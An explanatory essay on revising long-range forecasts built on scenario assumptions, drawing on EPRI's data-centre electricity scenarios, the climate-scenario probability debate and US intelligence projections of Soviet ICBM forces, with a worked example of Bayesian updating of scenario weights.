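# Revising long-range capability forecasts that rest on scenario assumptions

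## What a forecast under an assumption is

A capability forecast is an estimate of what a country, an industry or a technology will be able to do at a future date, or of how much capacity it will have by then. When the date is many years off, forecasters usually start by assuming something about how events will unfold, for example that a policy stays in place or that AI progress is fast, and base their estimate on that assumption.

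In February 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the American power industry, estimated that data centres will use 9%, 13% or 17% of US electricity in 2030 (*Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs*, 2026). All three figures come from one study of existing and planned sites. They differ because EPRI made a different assumption for each about how many of the planned sites will be running by then.

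For the 9% figure, EPRI assumes that developers finish most of what is now under construction and a quarter of the projects in advanced planning. For the 17% figure, it assumes they finish everything under construction and in advanced planning, plus 30% of the projects in early planning. The two figures correspond to roughly 380 and 790 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 177 to 192 in 2024.

### The terms

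A *scenario* is a described course of events that a forecaster assumes, without necessarily thinking it likely. Planners took the word from film and theatre, where it means a brief sketch of a story. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, they adopted it through the crisis exercises of the 1940s and 1950s, most of which the RAND Corporation developed. The *condition* is the statement that the forecast takes as true. The condition of EPRI's high case is that all the advanced projects and 30% of the early ones are running by 2030.

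A *conditional forecast* is an estimate of the outcome if the condition holds, so 17% is a conditional forecast. An *unconditional forecast* is an estimate of what will happen, all things considered. EPRI does not offer an unconditional forecast of the share. It gives a range of scenarios because it does not know how many announced projects will go ahead, how fast they will ramp up or how widely people will use AI.

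*Projection* has a less settled meaning. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program found that writers tend to use "prediction" and "forecast" for the statements they are most confident in, and "projection" for weaker ones that may explicitly depend on assumptions. A sharper distinction is that a projection is the result of a calculation from stated assumptions, and it becomes a conditional forecast when the forecaster also vouches for the calculation (the *conditional model*) and is willing to say that the outcome will be close to that result if the assumptions hold. The forecaster doesn't claim in either case that the assumptions will hold. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a textbook chapter, points out that each forecast of this kind may have a low probability of coming true.

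A scenario often bundles several conditions together. EPRI's *Data Centers Could Consume up to 9% of U.S. Electricity Generation* describes an earlier set of four scenarios in which data center electricity consumption grows by between 3.7% and 15% a year from 2023 to 2030. Over the seven years, consumption rises by about 30% in the lowest scenario and to more than two and a half times its starting level in the highest. The lowest scenario assumes both limited public uptake of AI tools and high gains in efficiency, so someone who expects slow uptake but poor efficiency gains can't use its figure.

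### How the scenarios add up to one forecast

Conditional and unconditional forecasts are tied together by a piece of elementary probability, the law of total probability. Let *y* be some outcome, say "data centres use more than 15% of US electricity in 2030", and let *s* stand for each scenario in turn. Then

P(y) = Σ P(s) · P(y | s)

The formula multiplies the probability of the outcome within each scenario by the probability of that scenario, then adds up the results. P(s) is the *scenario weight*. The scenarios must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so that exactly one of them comes true.

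The same rule works for averages. The unconditional mean is the sum of the conditional means, each multiplied by its scenario's weight. Suppose someone gives EPRI's low, medium and high cases weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, and treats the three figures as the means. The unconditional mean is then 0.3 × 9 + 0.5 × 13 + 0.2 × 17, which is 12.6%. No set of weights could give less than 9% or more than 17%, because a weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers it averages. So a planner whose overall estimate is 20%, and whose highest scenario is 17%, has either made a mistake or believes in a scenario that is missing from the list.

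EPRI's three cases leave out some possible futures, such as a slump in which AI investment collapses and data centres stay at 5% of US electricity. If a forecaster gives that slump a 60% chance and divides the rest among EPRI's cases in the same proportions as before, the mean drops to about 8%, below EPRI's lowest figure. Taken literally, a scenario in which exactly 25% of advanced projects get built also has almost no chance of happening. To give it a weight, a forecaster has to treat it as representing a range of similar futures and say roughly where that range ends.

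Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues (2003), in *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting*, built an example in which the slices are exact. They simulated 2,000 futures for the world's population and sorted them by the average number of children per woman between 2000 and 2050. Low fertility meant fewer than 1.6 and high fertility more than 1.8. They chose those cut-offs so that each group held a third of the futures, which makes every scenario weight one third. With life expectancy in its middle range, the median world population in 2050 came out at 7.7 billion under low fertility and 10.0 billion under high fertility. Over all 2,000 futures the median was 8.8 billion. (Medians obey the same bound as means, although the overall median need not equal the weighted average of the separate ones.)

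Their results also show how a conditional forecast can mislead when readers ignore its condition. Within the low-fertility group, 80% of the futures ended between 7.0 and 8.3 billion people, so only about one in ten ended above 8.3 billion. Across all the futures, the chance of passing 8.3 billion was better than even. A reader who took the low-fertility range for an unconditional forecast would be badly overconfident, even if the demography contained no errors. When a forecast misses, it therefore matters whether the assumption did not hold (*scenario deviation*) or the reasoning under that assumption was faulty (*model error*).

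### Why planners assume something first

Even if people ultimately want an unconditional forecast, a conditional one is useful when the condition is the planner's own choice. A ministry deciding whether to pass a law wants to know what would happen with and without it, and has no use for an estimate of its own chances of passing the law. The same condition can be a choice for one reader and a risk for another. A government can decide whether to impose a national cap on emissions, but a town working out how high to build a sea wall has to treat that cap as one more uncertainty.

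In other cases somebody else knows the answer and keeps it secret. A defence ministry may have a fair idea of how many missiles a rival's factories can produce, but very little idea of how many the rival's leaders want. Those leaders may not have decided yet. The ministry's analysts can still assume a goal and work out the force that would follow from it.

Some conditions are very hard to quantify. O'Neill (2003), in *Conditional Probabilistic Population Projections*, gives the example of economic growth over several decades, which is difficult to forecast partly because nobody can say whether trade barriers will rise or fall. If forecasters consider only the futures in which barriers fall and globalisation moves fast, they have far fewer possibilities to think about, and O'Neill expects them to judge growth better as a result. He offers this as an intuition and does not test it. He also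 notes that the condition has to be relevant to the outcome. Assuming something about trade would do little for a forecast of earthquakes.

### The dispute over scenario probabilities

Climate researchers debated in 2001 who, if anyone, should supply the weights, and they raised most of the points made since.

The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions for the 21st century. Six modelling teams produced them from four "storylines", which differed in how far the world globalised and whether it put the economy or the environment first. Annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 ranged from below the level at the time to five times that level. The IPCC declined to name a most likely scenario and gave none of them a probability.

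The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that May, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that combating global warming requires first assessing how likely it is. Two of the scenarios' authors, Grubler and Nakicenovic, replied in July. They wrote in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

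Schneider argued that politicians need odds as well as consequences, because they have to weigh climate change against housing, security and clean water. If the experts will not estimate the odds, he said, politicians will guess at what the experts think. Within weeks, scientists did something similar. Wigley and Raper (2001) wanted a probability distribution for future warming, found no weights in the IPCC's report, and so assumed that all 35 of the scenarios they used were equally likely. Equal weights favour the storylines that the modellers happened to write up more often, so one written up ten times counts twice as much as one written up five times.

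Some of Schneider's other arguments are weaker. Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, asked why his opponents were not all working to stop the next ten-kilometre asteroid, and answered that everyone knows the odds, about one in 100 million per year. The comparison shows that people need odds to set priorities, but the asteroid odds rest on a long record of past impacts, and no comparable record exists for the course of the 21st century. He also reported asking his lecture audiences whether a world of egalitarian sharing was more probable than one of business as usual and personal gain, and said that of thousands of people no more than half a dozen had ever thought so. At best, a show of hands on a question worded like that ranks the two scenarios without giving their probabilities.

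On the other side, Grubler and Nakicenovic worried about how many probabilities would be needed. As O'Neill summarises their argument, one would need odds for population, growth, technology and diet, and also for every way in which these affect one another. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, make a more general objection. They use the term *deep uncertainty* for cases where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of the system, the probabilities of its inputs or the values by which to rank the results. Under such conditions, they argue, people believe whichever expert probabilities suit their politics, and then treat the numbers as facts about the world. People may also react to a forecast in ways that change the outcome, as when a high probability of disaster leads them to prevent it. Dessai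 and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, regard behaviour of that kind as largely intractable for prediction.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Predicting what will happen requires weighting the scenarios, even if the weights go unstated. A utility that plans for EPRI's 13% and ignores the other figures has in effect given the middle case a weight of one. Someone deciding what to do may need much less. Lempert and colleagues point out that one policy can beat another under any probabilities that satisfy some rough inequality, such as "high climate sensitivity is more likely than low". The objection about interactions is strong for a storyline that covers diets, trade and family size for a century, but weaker when the scenarios differ mainly in how many data centres get finished in four years.

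As a compromise, O'Neill proposed assigning probabilities to outcomes within each storyline, P(y | s), but not to the storylines themselves, P(s). A similar-looking proposal by Sanderson and colleagues, with whom O'Neill also worked, starts instead from a full unconditional distribution and sorts it to get the conditional forecasts, so someone must already have assigned all the probabilities. Their method lets policymakers ask "what if?" without giving up probabilities, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks the probabilities were baseless to begin with.

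Researchers still disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and Bosetti, 2019) is a subjective expert assessment of the emission scenarios. *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), a reply to another call for scenario probabilities, again recommended looking for responses that work across many scenarios. In contrast, the EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* derives probabilities from 5,905 published estimates of the social cost of carbon, with a median warming of around 2.7°C by 2100. Anyone who assigns probabilities should expect to update them with Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

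### Seeing and doing, capability and intention

"If X" can mean either that we learn X has happened or that someone makes X happen. Suppose an analyst learns that a state has approved an unusual number of new power lines. She should raise her forecast of the state's data-centre capacity, partly because the lines let data centres connect, and partly because regulators tend to approve lines where developers are already queuing. A governor who orders the same lines in a state with no queue should expect a smaller rise, because data centres could connect but no developers are waiting to build them. Statisticians write the analyst's question as P(y | s) and the governor's as P(y | do(s)).

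The total-probability formula uses the analyst's version. A planner who chooses the condition herself needs the governor's version, and the two can differ whenever the condition tends to occur alongside other things. When Sanderson and colleagues sort their simulated futures by fertility, they learn what accompanies low fertility, which need not be what a policy to lower fertility would cause. The difference is probably small in their simulation, because they assume that surprises in fertility are unrelated to surprises in mortality within each region. That assumption may not hold in actual countries.

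Forecasters also need to distinguish capability, which is what an actor could do, from intention, which is what it will choose to do. A data centre with a 1,000-megawatt connection could draw 1,000 megawatts, but according to EPRI the peak demand of such sites is typically well below their stated maximum, and new ones take several years to ramp up. An announcement of a new site is evidence of intention, and EPRI advises treating it as a sign of what is in the pipeline. Whether the grid can serve the site is a question of capability. Power plants and transmission lines often take many years to build, while a data centre takes only a few, so the grid may not be ready in time.

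Capability and intentions are fairly easy to separate over a single year. An analyst can count a rival's missile factories and work out the most they could produce without predicting what its leaders will order. Over ten years this no longer works, because the factories of 2036 depend on what the rival decides to build in 2028. A long-range capability forecast therefore includes a forecast of intentions, usually as an assumption.

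## How US intelligence projected Soviet missile forces, and revised the figures

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States. The press called the difference the "missile gap", but it turned out not to exist. In early 1960, US intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The actual number was four, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter.

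The US government has since declassified the forecasts behind this error. Most were National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA drafted and the State Department and the military intelligence services then approved. An agency that disagreed could put its own figures in a footnote, so readers can compare the different figures that agencies drew from the same evidence.

### A programme invented to test feasibility

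The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. That December, US intelligence agencies issued a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They had no direct evidence of mass production or launch sites, so they took a hypothetical programme of 500 missiles at 50 sites and asked whether the Soviet economy could carry it out. They wrote that they had chosen these figures arbitrarily and had no evidence of a Soviet plan to build such a force.

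The agencies assumed that Soviet industry would start at six or seven missiles a month and reach about 40 a month after 10 to 14 months. It would have to make more than 700 missiles to get 500 to the sites, because the rest would go to training, testing and spares. If monthly output climbs steadily for a year and then stays at 40, total output passes 700 after about 23 months. The sites would take between 9 and 24 months to build, depending on how much blast they had to withstand, and the whole system would cost the equivalent of 2.2 to 3.5 billion dollars. The agencies judged that the Soviet Union could afford this. They concluded that it could have 500 missiles two or at most three years after its first ten, which they expected between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

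This conclusion describes only what was possible. But the agencies had also defined a "substantial" capability, again arbitrarily, as 500 missiles, and their first conclusion was that the Soviet Union would seek a substantial capability as fast as it could. Anyone who combined the two conclusions would get a forecast of 500 missiles by mid-1962 at the latest, even though the figure of 500 was not based on any evidence about the Soviet Union.

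The assumed pace changed first. In November 1958, after ten Soviet ICBM tests, a CIA advisory panel of missile experts, led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, the Soviet Union had carried out only 15 more, and the panel concluded that the programme was deliberately paced, not a crash effort. The expected number of tests had served as a *signpost*, an observation named in advance that shows whether an assumption is holding.

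Its members also had no doubt that the Soviet Union would deploy its first ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, but they turned out to be wrong. They had based this inference on the missile's continued tests and the lack of any sign of a successor.

### From a goal to a number

The agencies approved their next major forecast of missile numbers, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, in February 1960. The estimate, available from the State Department's Office of the Historian, describes its judgment about Soviet force goals as the critical feature of the whole forecast.

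US intelligence analysts started with the targets and calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need for various purposes. They used the estimated accuracy and reliability of the Soviet missile and assumed that the United States would carry out its approved military programmes. They calculated that with 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, the Soviet Union could be very confident of severely damaging the unprotected American missile sites and the bases of the Strategic Air Command, which flew the American nuclear bombers.

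They then asked whether Soviet leaders would want such a force. Even after a successful strike, the Soviet Union would face retaliation from submarines, carriers, the few protected missile sites and bombers already in the air. The majority thought Soviet planners would not regard this as decisive superiority. Building the force by mid-1961 would also require a crash programme, and there was no indication of one. The majority therefore assumed that the Soviet Union had a more modest goal, a force large enough to deter an attack and to strike first if war seemed imminent, which fitted the orderly pace of the tests. On that assumption, they projected 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961, 250 to 350 a year later and 350 to 450 in mid-1963. According to Parkinson and Potter, the bottom of the range corresponded to the output of one missile factory and the top to that of two.

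The head of Air Force intelligence, Major General James Walsh, dissented. He believed that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority and would pay for it. He projected 185 launchers in mid-1961, 385 in 1962, 640 in 1963 and 880 in mid-1964. Everyone agreed that Soviet industry could produce the force he projected for the first two years, so the dispute over those years was about Soviet intentions.

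Although Walsh assumed a more ambitious Soviet goal, his figure for 1961, 185, fell inside the majority's range. One reason is that he credited the Soviet missile with better accuracy and reliability, so fewer would be needed to destroy the same targets. An accurate count of launchers in mid-1961 could have shown that both sides were wrong, as it eventually did, but because their estimates overlapped, a count of 180 would not have shown which side was right about Soviet goals. Their figures did not separate clearly until 1963.

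The estimates' shift from assuming a crash programme to assuming an orderly one caused political trouble. The Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, told Congress in January 1960 that the estimates now considered what the Soviet Union intended to do as well as what it could do. Senators wanted to know why the standard had changed. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, replied that the agencies were not relying only on a new standard and that growing evidence had given analysts some understanding of the actual Soviet programme. His answer was only partly convincing, since nobody had found an operational launch site outside the test range.

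The scarcity of evidence for missile construction puzzled the CIA's own analysts. Roland Inlow, who ran the agency's missile branch, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might require as many as 500,000 construction workers. Gaps in U-2 spy plane coverage could explain why nobody had photographed the sites, but not why work on that scale had left so few other traces. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights over Soviet territory ended. In August the intelligence agencies gave up on agreeing a single figure and printed three projected programmes, with 200, 400 or 700 ICBMs by mid-1963, along with 36 dissenting footnotes.

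### Factories, building sites and launchers

In June 1961 the agencies tried to estimate the size of the Soviet missile force from physical evidence. Annex C of the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) covers the test range, the factories and the launch sites.

They knew most about the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had tested the SS-6 there from a huge pad served directly by railway, called Area A. In late 1959 it began building a pair of simpler pads, Area C, to which lorries would probably bring the missiles. The analysts offered three hypotheses:

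- The Soviet Union had developed the missile first and the launch site afterwards. Area C was the prototype of the first operational site, so there was little or no deployment before 1961.
- It had developed the missile and a railway-served site together. Deployment began in early 1960 and had grown steadily since. Area C was then either a second type of site for the same missile or a site for a new one.
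- It had deployed a few missiles at railway-served sites in 1960, and was now starting a larger second phase on the pattern of Area C.

Each explanation had a precedent in an earlier Soviet missile programme, and the test data were not enough to show which was right. The first two both turned out to be partly right. There had been very little deployment, and Area C was for a new missile.

The analysts assumed that one large factory would build up production over about 18 months to a peak of 10 to 15 missiles a month. It would have made 200 to 300 missiles by mid-1961. Tests and space launches would have used some of these, leaving about 125 to 200 for operational units.

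US intelligence analysts thought a Soviet launch complex probably had four or six launchers and took 18 to 24 months to bring into service. They concluded that site construction limited the pace of deployment, because missile production stops being the bottleneck once a production line is running.

This can be checked against their own planning factors. A factory making 10 to 15 missiles a month makes 120 to 180 a year. The annex assumes that total production is 50% larger than operational needs, which leaves 80 to 120 for the operational force. It also assumes three missiles for every two launchers, so one factory could equip about 53 to 80 new launchers a year. The analysts estimated that the Soviet Union was bringing 50 to 100 launchers a year into service, so a single factory would have been a constraint near the top of that range. Their conclusion depends on the Soviet Union being able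 to open a second factory, which was reasonable to believe of a country with so much heavy industry.

The rate of 50 to 100 launchers a year is the most important number in the annex and has the weakest support. The analysts wrote that they had taken into account the grouping of launchers into complexes and the time needed to build them, but they showed no calculation leading from these to the rate. They described it as consistent with their sense of the programme's tempo. The Army and Navy objected that the evidence showed only that such a rate was within gross Soviet capabilities. Yet the entire forecast follows from this rate and a starting level of 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961. Adding 50 launchers a year to the low figure and 100 a year to the high figure gives exactly the annex's ranges of 100 to 200 for mid-1962, 150 to 300 for mid-1963 and 200 to 400 for mid-1964.

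The inputs also imply how many launch complexes there should have been for US intelligence to find. If the Soviets built 50 launchers a year and each site took 18 months, 75 launchers would be under construction at any moment, in at least a dozen complexes of six. The analysts thought another 10 to 15 complexes were already operational, so even the low end of the forecast required more than 20, finished or unfinished. US intelligence had about a dozen suspected areas, some of which might hold more than one complex, and had confirmed none of them.

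The agencies disagreed about what this absence meant. The Army and Navy argued that work on such a large and cumbersome missile would have shown up, and estimated that "a few" launchers were operational. The Air Force replied that Soviet secrecy was so tight, and coverage so patchy, that the United States could not expect to find more than a small part of the programme. It estimated at least 120 launchers, rising to 850 by mid-1964 and 1,450 by mid-1966. Both arguments depend on how likely a search was to find an existing site. The majority acknowledged that they could not be sure whether poor coverage or a small deployment explained the lack of evidence.

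The State Department's intelligence chief made a different objection. He wanted the estimate to give both the probable Soviet force and the largest possible one, which he put at 200 launchers. He considered 200 much less likely than 100, but thought policymakers needed to know whether they could rule it out. The request was sensible, because readers given only a "probable" range have to guess what lies beyond it, and in 1961 the possibilities outside the range mattered more than those inside. But the actual force was smaller than the low end of both the State Department's range and the majority's.

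### The revision of September 1961

The agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength from 50–100 launchers to 10–25 in a little over three months. The revised estimate appears in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961).

The most important new evidence came from US Corona reconnaissance satellites, which had started returning usable pictures in August 1960. By September 1961 analysts had positively identified three ICBM complexes, all still under construction. They had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had found none in many of the places they had suspected.

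The photographs also changed the analysts' view of the missile. The pads at the new complexes resembled Area C, and after re-examining the tests the analysts decided that Area C was for a smaller, second-generation missile. This helped explain the test record. In June they had been puzzled that only six of the first ten ICBM firings of 1961 reached the target area, when about 80% of earlier flights had succeeded. By September they could separate the firings by type, and 12 of 13 launches with the old booster had gone well, compared with only about half of the 26 with new vehicles.

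In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was passing secrets to Britain and the United States, reported that the great ICBM programme was a bluff and practically did not exist. A footnote in the June annex mentions clandestine reports that talk of "hundreds" of missiles was idle for now, but the majority had not lowered their range of estimates to match. Parkinson and Potter think Penkovsky's testimony weakened the case for a large SS-6 force but was not enough to settle the matter.

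For mid-1963 the agencies now forecast 75 to 125 launchers, and this time they showed the calculation. The best-observed complex, Yur'ya, had eight launchers, so they took eight as typical. For the high figure they assumed that eight complexes were under construction and that work on four more would start by the end of 1961, and added these to a current force of 25:

(8 + 4) × 8 + 25 = 121, or about 125

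For the low figure they assumed six complexes under construction, two more to start, and a current force of 10:

(6 + 2) × 8 + 10 = 74, or about 75

The cut-off is the end of 1961 because the high case assumes that building time would fall to about 18 months, so a complex begun in December 1961 would be ready in mid-1963 and anything begun later would not count. The analysts had found three complexes and suspected a fourth, in a search that covered somewhat more than half the likely area. Doubling three or four gives the figure of six to eight complexes. They don't say they reasoned this way, but they do say they were allowing for undiscovered sites.

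The figure for launchers per complex rose from the four or six assumed in June to eight. This alone would have raised the forecast, but the fall in the number of complexes outweighed it.

The table shows how the forecasts changed. Analysts worked out the numbers in the last row later in the 1960s, and Parkinson and Potter report them.

| Estimate of ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
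|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| June 1961, majority | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 (September) | no figure | 75–125 |
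| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| Actual | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The September forecast for mid-1963 was right, but partly by luck. The analysts had expected little growth before the second half of 1962, but the force reached 38 by mid-1962. Then, according to a later estimate also published by the Office of the Historian, the Soviet Union interrupted deployment that summer and autumn, apparently for technical reasons. The interruption helped offset the early growth.

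In February 1960 the majority and the Air Force argued about whether the Soviet Union wanted deterrence or superiority. Both assumed it would pursue its goal with the SS-6, and that assumption was wrong. The missile was reliable but enormous, it could not be kept fueled for long, and Soviet leaders chose to build only a handful while they worked on something better. Parkinson and Potter write that the main flaw of the 1960 estimate was that the analysts did not know about this decision. They add that the analysts had relied on their strongest evidence, which was the continued testing of the SS-6.

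In September the agencies repeated their assumption that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable. They had changed only their view of when the Soviets would reach that goal and which missile they would use. They thought that 100 or even 150 launchers a year would be feasible from about 1963, but declined to give totals for later years because they had not yet reviewed the other considerations that would affect Soviet plans.

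The analysts had reason to keep their central assumption even after the evidence had disproved the forecast built on it. The evidence concerned only the force that existed at the time, and a country that has just started building a better missile may well want several hundred. The Soviet Union did, going from roughly 200 ICBMs in 1964–65 to 570 by mid-1967, according to *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974).

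Analysts had also misjudged which targets the Soviet Union would put first. In September 1961 it had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. The agencies admitted that Soviet planners seemed to want more of these launchers than analysts had assumed. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, calculated that by 1963 forecasts had underestimated medium- and intermediate-range launchers by about as much as they had overestimated ICBMs.

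### Forecasts that were too low

Wohlstetter was attacking a popular theory of the arms race, which held that the United States regularly overestimated future Soviet forces, built weapons to match the exaggerated threat, and so drove the Soviet Union to build more. To test the claim about overestimation, he went through the Secretaries of Defense's annual programme statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972 and collected every long-range forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers that he could check against what the Soviet Union had deployed by mid-1972. He preferred these forecasts to the intelligence estimates because they were precise, Secretaries used them to justify spending, and a Secretary had said that his high figures exceeded the highest in the intelligence estimates.

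There were 51 forecasts, each with a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the actual force, the middle of the range exceeded it twice, and the high figure exceeded it nine times. According to *Rivals, But No "Race"* (Wohlstetter 1974), the Soviet Union deployed more than the Secretary's highest figure in the other 42 cases. The middle of the range averaged 67% of the actual number for ICBMs, 74% for submarine-launched missiles, 77% for medium bombers and 91% for heavy bombers.

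Many of these 51 forecasts are successive forecasts of a single build-up by the same department, so they are not independent tests. If one missed the build-up, the next was likely to miss it too. The count still refutes the claim that American officials always overestimated, but it is weaker evidence that they generally tended to underestimate.

Wohlstetter learned more by splitting the missile forecasts in two. When a Secretary forecast the force four years ahead, part of the total was already in service or under construction, and American satellites could see it. Estimates of how many launchers already started would be finished by a given date were very good, averaging 3% too low for ICBMs and 2% too high for submarine missiles. Nearly all of the error was in predicting how many new launchers the Soviet Union would decide to build. Excluding the launchers already visible, the actual increase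 in ICBMs averaged three times the middle of the forecast range, and the increase in submarine missiles averaged about double.

The replies, which *Foreign Policy* printed with his second article, challenged his choice of what to count. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone said that few analysts believed estimates were always too high. In their view, the United States was typically slow to expect Soviet breakthroughs, then too quick to expect mass production, and then surprised by how long production continued. They also argued that the number of missiles is a poor measure of a threat. The United States had expected the Soviet Union to get accurate missiles with several independently aimed warheads sooner than it did, so officials could have underestimated the number of missiles while overestimating what they could do. This is a good objection to any conclusion about the Soviet threat as a whole,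 but it does not change the launcher counts.

Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, added the case of a forecast that may have proved wrong partly because the United States acted on it. He recalled that the United States once expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 2,000 long-range missile interceptors and another 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviet Union had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. Meanwhile, the United States had put multiple warheads on its own missiles, partly to get through the expected defences, and Nitze thought this had persuaded the Soviet Union that the defences were not worth building. If he was right, an analyst who scored the forecast as a simple overestimate would ignore the effect of the American response.

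The columnist Joseph Alsop, who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", thought Wohlstetter had understated the optimism of American intelligence. He claimed that in October 1960 about 30% of the intelligence community still feared a gap, and that doing nothing therefore meant accepting a 30% chance of national destruction. He was wrong to treat the share of experts who feared a gap as the probability that one existed, and to assume that a Soviet lead in missiles would have made destruction certain.

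By the Wilson Center's account, people in the intelligence community and the Johnson administration began to see the estimates of Soviet strategic forces as a problem in the mid-1960s, when the forces grew unexpectedly, and the estimates of 1966 and 1967 gave significantly different numbers of future ICBMs. The CIA evaluated its record for 1966 to 1975 in a February 1976 paper. Its later volume of estimates, *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, includes a commentary on the forecasts of the 1960s. The near-term forecasts were more accurate than those for several years ahead, and the forecasts were generally too low. The shortfall in ICBM launchers was about as large as the earlier excess, but it was a far smaller percentage of the force. A forecast of 400 launchers is more than four times an actual force of 91, while the same error of 309 launchers is less than a third of a force of 1,000.

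In 1976 a group of outside experts known as Team B revisited the question that had divided the agencies in 1960. Their report, reprinted in part in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), describes their mandate as determining whether a good case could be made that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the official estimates allowed. They set out to examine what the Soviet Union wanted to achieve, without assessing its chances of success. A group with that mandate could show that the estimates had neglected a possibility, but was less able to judge how likely it was, because nobody had asked the group to make an equally good case for modest objectives.

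### Whether the first correction caused the second error

Wohlstetter suggested that the failed missile gap forecast was partly responsible for the later underestimates, because such a bad public failure encourages a swing to the opposite extreme. He thought the overestimates had begun in the same way, after the first Soviet ICBM test in 1957 came earlier than American analysts had expected.

The timing doesn't fit very well with the idea that officials were overreacting to an embarrassment, since their forecasts should then have been worst just after it. In February 1962, five months after the large revision, the Secretary of Defense forecast 350 to 650 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1967. The actual number was about 570, within the range and not far above its middle. The few forecasts whose high figures reached the actual force came at the start of the period, and the large shortfalls came later.

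Wohlstetter's other explanation, that officials misunderstood Soviet goals, fits better. Many American strategists believed that a country needs only enough missiles to destroy some of its enemy's cities, and they assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. In April 1965, when the Soviet force stood near 200 missiles, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said there was no indication that the Soviet Union wanted a strategic force as large as the American one. When the Soviet force kept growing, officials raised the assumed goal a little and expected the growth to stop there.

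McNamara may have been right about Soviet plans in 1965, and the plans may have changed afterward. The agencies had warned in 1961 that Soviet leaders might not yet have decided on their force for the middle of the decade. But a change of plans can't excuse the later forecasts. In January 1968 McNamara reported that the number of operational Soviet launchers had risen from 340 to 720 in a year. He predicted that the build-up would slow, and his classified forecast for 1972 was far too low.

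Memory of the missile gap may still have made high forecasts harder to believe in those years. Wohlstetter says commentators dismissed reports of the Soviet build-up as the Pentagon's annual attempt to scare Congress into a bigger budget. But he offers no direct evidence that this skepticism affected the forecasters, and a single swing from too high to too low is not enough to show that the first error caused the second.

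## How evidence changes a forecast that rests on an assumption

A forecaster can revise a forecast built from scenarios by changing the weights on the scenarios, the estimate of what would happen within a scenario, or the list of scenarios. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, write each scenario's forecast as p(y | A, M), the distribution of an outcome y given assumptions A and a model M. Forecasters can revise the assumptions and the estimates based on them separately. In September 1961, for example, US intelligence kept its assumption about Soviet goals but changed its estimate of how soon the Soviet Union would reach them.

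Suppose a forecaster wants to know how many gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity a country will have in ten years. She expects 100 GW if growth is slow and 250 GW if it is fast, and gives these scenarios weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Her unconditional mean is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 250 = 160 GW.

### Changing the weights

A year later, developers order an unusually large number of transformers, which data centres need to connect to the grid. The forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance of happening under fast growth and a 20% chance under slow growth. Bayes' rule gives the new odds, where E is the evidence:

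P(fast | E) / P(slow | E) = P(fast) / P(slow) × P(E | fast) / P(E | slow)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which here is 3. The odds of fast growth were 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3, and multiplying by 3 makes them 2 to 1. The weights become 1/3 for slow growth and 2/3 for fast growth, and the mean rises to 200 GW.

Evidence is *diagnostic* when it is much more likely under one scenario than under another. Only the ratio of the two probabilities affects how far the scenario weights move, so an event with a 3% chance under fast growth and a 1% chance under slow growth would move them as far as an event with chances of 60% and 20%. If developers announce new sites whenever credit is cheap, whether or not they go on to build them, even a record year of announcements should barely change the weights.

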